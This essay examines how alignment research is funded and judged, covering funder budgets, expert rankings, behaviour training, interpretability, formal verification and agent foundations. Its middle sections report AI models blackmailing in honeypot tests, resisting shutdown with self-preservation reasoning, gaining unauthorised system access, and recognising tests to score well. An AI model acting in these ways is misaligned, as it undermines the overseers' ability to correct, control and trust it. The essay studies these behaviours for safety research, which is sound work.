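| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |

These amounts cover much more than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The table leaves out what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on their own alignment teams, so it doesn't show the companies' share of the field's funding. Among outside funders, though, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money in 2025. If its staff undervalue an approach, researchers will struggle to find the money elsewhere.

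The best public evidence of the staff's preferences is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Stars marked eight favourites:

- finding inputs that make a model misbehave;
- testing systems meant to control untrustworthy AI;
- planting hidden faults in models to see whether safety training removes them;
- finding alternatives to training models on attacks;
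- studying models that pretend to be aligned;
- detecting hidden messages in a model's written reasoning;
- putting interpretability to practical use;
- estimating how often a model will do something rare and harmful.

All eight areas involve studying or improving the kind of neural network that companies already build. Three other areas had to meet a higher standard: designing more transparent language models, clarifying the risks of powerful AI through conceptual work, and finding entirely new ways to align superintelligence. Agent foundations did not have its own heading.

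The higher standard for new ideas is surprising, because Open Philanthropy wrote in the same document that it was "far from confident" that any existing technique would work on AI far beyond human level, and that it wanted "a more principled theory" of how such systems behave. It was not rejecting all theory, since it invited theoretical work on why networks generalise well or badly. It also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsh on proposals near their own expertise, but familiarity can still help an area if it determines which proposals a funder invites.

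The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tried to counter the influence of fashion on research funding. It said in its call for the Alignment Project, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, that it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrated. Familiarity also influenced the list, as the institute explained in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that some areas had more detail than others largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them.

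The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include economists who study incentives, physicists who want to make training more predictable, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is designing an AI with as little agency as possible. The selection criteria included feasibility, innovation and the team's capability. A funder could hardly ignore capability, but judgements of it will depend partly on reputation.

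Researchers the project turned down may have to wait for another chance. UK AISI had promised a second round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

Principled methods have also attracted public money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that another British agency, ARIA, had already committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. That was more than twice the Alignment Project's budget for all 60 of its projects.

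### How the money compares with specialists' rankings

Funders seldom publish totals for each approach. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites a LessWrong analysis which found that Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That leaves about $9 million for everything else. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in the same year, so the two analyses probably classified some grants differently. Both totals are far below the $168 million, including security and training, that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024.

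In *Expert Survey* (2025), the most systematic survey of priorities, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They scored each area by multiplying its importance by its tractability, or how much progress researchers could make with a given amount of money and time. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would score 10 out of a possible 25, while one rated 4 for both would score 16.

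Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first in *Expert Survey*, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on how AI systems interact with one another also ranked highly, while theoretical work ranked lower. Specialists rated eight areas as highly important but thought $10 million over two years would not achieve much in them.

An earlier set of interviews, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, found the most enthusiasm for interpretability, black-box tests of models, and governance. The interviewer warned that the sample was not representative.

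The grants and the specialists' rankings agree more than they would if simple prejudice explained the funding. Tests of what AI systems can do received most of the 2024 grant money in the LessWrong analysis, and they dominated the specialists' top ten a year later. All the research outside evaluations and benchmarks received only 32% of that money, yet interpretability alone made up 35% of safety research in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Agent foundations made up less than 2% of the papers.

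Funders and specialists can agree and both be wrong. They read many of the same papers, and specialists may rate their own area highly or know which areas are easiest to get funded. In the 1970s, for example, most AI researchers would have agreed that neural networks were a poor investment.

### Why a gap need not mean bias

Differences in cost alone can produce a large funding gap between methods. Suppose a funder supports ten theorists at $200,000 each and ten experimental projects at $1 million each, because the experiments need a lot of computing. Theory then makes up half of the projects but gets only 17% of the money. Paper counts can also mislead, since a theorist may spend three years on one proof while an experimental group publishes six papers.

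Some work is also hard to carry out even with all the money a funder can offer. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to build a new, more transparent kind of language model that was at least as good as Pythia, a family of small open models, though it did not expect the new model to compete with commercial ones. Training even a small model takes money and engineers that a theorist may not have. A funder may also receive few good proposals in an area it wants to support, and the published totals do not show what applicants asked for.

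Companies have their own reasons to pay for some kinds of alignment research, such as methods that make a model follow instructions, because customers want that. A philanthropist who thinks these methods are important may still give them very little, because companies are already doing the work. Company money can also reach independent researchers. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, although expert reviewers assessed the full proposals.

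Bias is harder to detect than any of these, because a prejudiced funder and a careful one may both reject the same proposal. Reputation has influenced alignment grants before. In 2017, an eminent researcher's praise helped MIRI win a larger grant from Open Philanthropy. But that grant supported a principled method and depended on an expert's reading of the work.

Researchers could test whether the higher standard Open Philanthropy set in 2025 was fair by comparing the projects that met it with those funded in the favoured areas. If proposals for entirely new approaches tend to look better on paper than they turn out to be, and the higher standard only corrects for this, the two groups should do about equally well. If the standard was unfairly high, the projects that met it should do better, because the funder will have rejected proposals as good as the ones it accepted elsewhere. The comparison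 would take years and a fair number of projects, and the people making it would first have to agree on what counts as success for a theory of superintelligence.

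## Are alignment approaches now judged by their results or by their standing?

Funders can't yet compare how favoured and unfavoured alignment projects turn out, but researchers already argue over the results of several approaches. These range from training a model to behave well, which often works for reasons nobody fully understands, to agent foundations, which explains a good deal about machines that nobody has built. If reputation decided these arguments, critics would object to how a method looks and keep objecting when its results improved.

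### Teaching a model why

In Anthropic's best-known test of misbehaviour, a model handles a fictional company's email and reads that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem. The test was partly meant to persuade people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team who wanted something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

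In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train the behaviour away. They measured success with three honeypot tests, which use invented situations to tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's averages over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
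|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of correct behaviour alone helped little. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues instructed a model to think carefully about honesty and human authority while writing its answers, then deleted the instruction before training on the answers. The trained model learned to reason this way without the instruction.

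The advice in the last row is more impressive because it is much less like the test. A person faces the dilemma, such as whether to bypass oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude's values through documents instead of conversations. They had a model write documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then trained a base model to predict this text as it had learned to predict ordinary text. Next, they trained it on general conversations to get it used to chatting, not to teach it any particular behaviour. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult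 conversations. None was specifically about blackmail, but a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the original test for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Sonnet 4 did behave considerably worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. They call their remedy "principled alignment training" because it teaches principles, but it is far from principled in the sense AI researchers usually mean. It involves writing thousands of wholesome stories, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why it works.

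Their colleague Jack Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is consistent with this, as it contains examples of both good and poor generalization. Training on imitation honeypots improved scores on the real ones but not on a separate, broader audit, on which the model trained on advice did best. Even after training on the constitution, a model's account of its own beliefs differed from its account of what Claude believes.

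Anthropic's record in 2026 gives Lindsey's warning more weight. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had applied the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* to its products since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat for reward.

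In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reported that Claude, working by itself, had found training fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each fix improved scores on the benchmarks Claude was targeting without making the model less capable. That is remarkable progress for very little human effort, but a model can improve on the target benchmark without improving elsewhere, as happened with the imitation honeypots.

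AI companies favour training because it works on their current products, while its critics mostly doubt that it will keep working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still worried a great deal about later ones. Ngo's complaint that such research speeds up AI is also about consequences. The serious objections to telling a machine uplifting stories as a safety method are about what it achieves, although the method would be easy to mock.

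### Taking a network apart

The most ambitious interpretability research aims "to completely specify a neural network's computation" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024), perhaps as explicitly as a programmer would write it. If it succeeded, researchers could read a trained network much as they read a rule-based planner. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.

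Researchers ran into trouble because a single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this. It redescribes the first network's activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list, and researchers hope that each item stands for one idea. For a sentence about Paris, it might turn thousands of numbers into 0.8 of "France", 0.5 of "city" and 0.3 of "travel", plus an error.

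Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It learned to reduce the autoencoders' error but did not know how much a smaller error mattered. The team had also predicted that a detector built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would now choose problems that matter for safety, test its ideas on measurable tasks and try the simplest method first.

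Work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic illustrates the new approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. The team computed the difference between the network activity produced by two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that difference while the model worked. With its recognition of tests partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of effort, did no better than this simple subtraction. The result also makes later Claude models' perfect scores on blackmail tests less reassuring.

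The DeepMind team's own example did not require looking inside a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

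Nanda and colleagues come close to admitting the kind of prejudice that critics once attributed to AI's founders. They describe "a strong bias among interpretability researchers (including ourselves)" towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, which they say often leads to poor decisions. They also no longer believe that examining a network's insides is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They thought sparse autoencoders had some use, but not enough to justify what the field had invested in them.

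Scientific appeal therefore probably drew more people to sparse autoencoders than the results justified. The case is weaker for interpretability as a whole, despite its large share of safety papers. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in July 2025, said Nanda's view of the field had changed from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Either view can justify working on interpretability, since a 3% chance of removing a danger completely is worth as much as a 90% chance of removing a thirtieth of it. Nanda and his colleagues were also explaining a change of plan, which gave them some reason to judge the old one harshly.

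Defenders of the original aim answered within days. Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compared the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Gao argued that someone who understands why a fix works can better tell when it will fail, and that future systems may be very different from present ones. Gao also pointed to progress in finding circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than 1,500 channels across over two dozen components. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

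The comparison favors the new work because the team trained special models to be easy to understand, as Gao partly concedes. Gao also admits that the strictest measures of understanding give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero". One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because no person can hold all the detail that an AI absorbs from the world. Christopher Potts responds to that sort of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, since people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, while biologists have neither advantage.

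*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the pragmatic standard is itself biased. It argues that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the surviving work will be "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". Koch and Peterson had made much the same complaint about benchmarks throughout AI. The same piece criticises natural language autoencoders, a newer technique in which Anthropic trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. A reader can't trace which part of the activity produced a given phrase, and the translation may be invented.

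Some researchers now think the field gave up too early on an even simpler method, studying the neurons themselves. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for superposition, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he now believes he misread it. A 2023 study of a small language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Using better tools on a modern model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative responses as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main job. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to have grown out of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

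Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% depends on what one counts as a single job. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found practical uses for single neurons. Using these neurons, they detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent several years on an elaborate substitute for something they could have studied directly. Even if they knew each neuron's job, they would still have to work out how billions of connections combine those jobs.

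Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. The shift was partly a response to earlier disappointments elsewhere. In addition, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. After the year's incidents, Anthropic also needed to find out what its models had been "thinking". The last two are reasons to look inside a network, though neither requires understanding all of it.

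### Proving that a plan is safe

Formal guarantees are the closest current approach to what David Parnas wanted, a program that somebody can show to be correct. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who included the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system of this kind has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings;
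- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check the plans or programs the network produces. Suppose a robot proposes a plan for moving 20 plates, and the specification allows at most a 100-in-a-million chance of breaking one. According to the world model, each move has at most a 4-in-a-million chance of breaking the plate. The total risk is at most 20 × 4 = 80 in a million, so the verifier accepts the plan.

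Suppose the world model leaves out the household's small child, who runs through the kitchen on one evening in 200 and makes the robot drop a plate on half of those evenings. That alone is a risk of 2,500 in a million, or 25 times the limit. The proof is still valid, but only for a kitchen without the child.

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British agency ARIA to develop the approach. The plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, build an AI that could use them, and try the result on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. It included £18 million for a new organisation to build the AI. ARIA dropped that part in late 2025, largely because general-purpose models were improving so fast that a specialised one no longer seemed worth building. The decision did not reflect a loss of faith in proof, and ARIA put more emphasis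 on the mathematical tools.

Proving a program correct used to take an enormous amount of work. In the best-known example, researchers proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. Few companies would put that much work into a program they meant to change next month. After the machine-written proofs of 2026, the work of writing a proof is no longer a convincing objection. An AI could write a program along with a proof that the program never reveals a password, and a small, trustworthy checker could confirm the proof even if nobody trusted the AI.

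Somebody still has to specify what to prove, and nobody can state "do not harm people" as precisely as mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis. Weld and Etzioni had the same difficulty with their planner in 1994, and a faster prover would not have helped them. Building an accurate world model is just as hard. The proof of seL4 depended on the processor behaving as its model described, but in 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which could extract secrets through side effects that the model omitted. To prove that a new drug is harmless, a verifier might have to model a person's body, which is far more complex than a processor.

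Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay arguing that proofs about symbols do not give strong guarantees about the physical world. He objected to what the method can deliver, not to its style. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, by contrast, had called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of a 2023 paper. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because proof has worked for software and simple machines, but nobody has yet shown that it can cover an AI acting freely among people. The approach has had little trouble attracting respected supporters or public money, so low standing is a poor explanation for its limited use.

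### What agent foundations can offer now

The main argument for agent foundations today is that its questions have reappeared in real systems. In a transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a model's stated reason for blackmailing Kyle is that it has the goal of serving American interests and "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". MIRI's researchers had expected almost exactly this reasoning when they studied the off switch.

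This is less of a success for the theory than it looks. The model may have been imitating science fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, rather than working out how best to serve its goal. Gemini resisted shutdown mainly because its instructions conflicted. After training on advice to other people, Claude considered the blackmail, rejected it and accepted the shutdown. The theory identified the temptation years in advance, but gave no reason to expect that training on a few million tokens of good advice would do so much to remove it.

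Better evidence comes from theory that makes new predictions about trained systems. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) that an agent which reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned to predict its surroundings. The proof also shows how to extract those predictions from the agent's choices. For example, a researcher could tell the table-clearing robot to make one of two outcomes happen over 100 attempts to lift a plate: either the plate slips at most *k* times, or it slips more often. A good agent pursues the more likely outcome. If plates slip 3% of the time, the chance of at most 2 slips is 42%, and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. The robot will therefore switch outcomes when *k* rises from 2 to 3, which reveals that it predicts about three slips in 100 attempts.

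The theorem holds regardless of the agent's design, which is what MIRI wanted from its theories. It assumes an environment that the agent can fully observe and whose rules never change, and it does not show where in a network the predictions are or what the agent wants. It does imply that a designer can't build a generally capable agent without giving it knowledge of the world. It also appeared at a leading machine learning conference, so mathematical work on idealised agents can win mainstream respect when it reaches a clear result.

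Theory has guided experiments on networks too. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on symbols from a source with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, and plotting those probabilities gives an intricate, repeating pattern. The researchers calculated this pattern in advance and then found it in the network's activity. Gao includes this line of research, computational mechanics, among the promising routes to full understanding, and it is close to the use of theory that Ngo hopes for. So far it has worked on sources far simpler than human language.

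The DeepMind interpretability team represents the opposing view fairly well. Nanda and colleagues want research to pay off within about ten years, and write that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". They add that they would welcome a complicated theoretical method that demonstrably worked, so their objection is to the lack of results. Forecasts of an early AGI strengthen that objection. If proofs become easier to produce, results may come sooner, but this will help least with the hardest part of the subject, which is finding definitions worth proving theorems about, such as a definition of what it means for an AI to accept correction.

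### Four approaches and four tests

The four tests for bias were meant for dismissals of a method. Full reverse-engineering had high standing for years, so the tests also apply to enthusiasm for it.

| Approach | Was contrary evidence available? | Did judgements rest on results or appearance? | Did equal evidence get equal treatment? | Did opinion move with the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training behaviour | Yes, for both supporters and critics | Mostly results | Mixed; good scores may partly reflect test recognition | Mostly, inside Anthropic; less clear among critics |
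| Full reverse-engineering | Yes; simpler methods often did as well | Mixed; appearance helped it | Mixed; short-term tasks may undervalue it | Yes, at two leading companies |
| Formal guarantees | Yes for software, hardly any for open-ended action | Mostly results | Mostly; a promised guarantee invites strict standards | Partly; proofs became cheap, but specifications did not |
| Agent foundations | Some, mostly from simple settings | Mixed; mostly results in recent criticism | Unclear; it has few comparable tests | Too early to tell |

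The column on equal treatment is the least certain. Training can show a lower rate of misbehaviour within weeks, while a theory of agents may have nothing to measure until someone builds the system it describes. Asking both for results on today's models therefore favours training, even though the test is the same. Exempting theory would be no fairer, because then no failure could count against it. Richens and Shai suggest a workable standard, in which a theorist makes an unexpected prediction about a network and then tests it.
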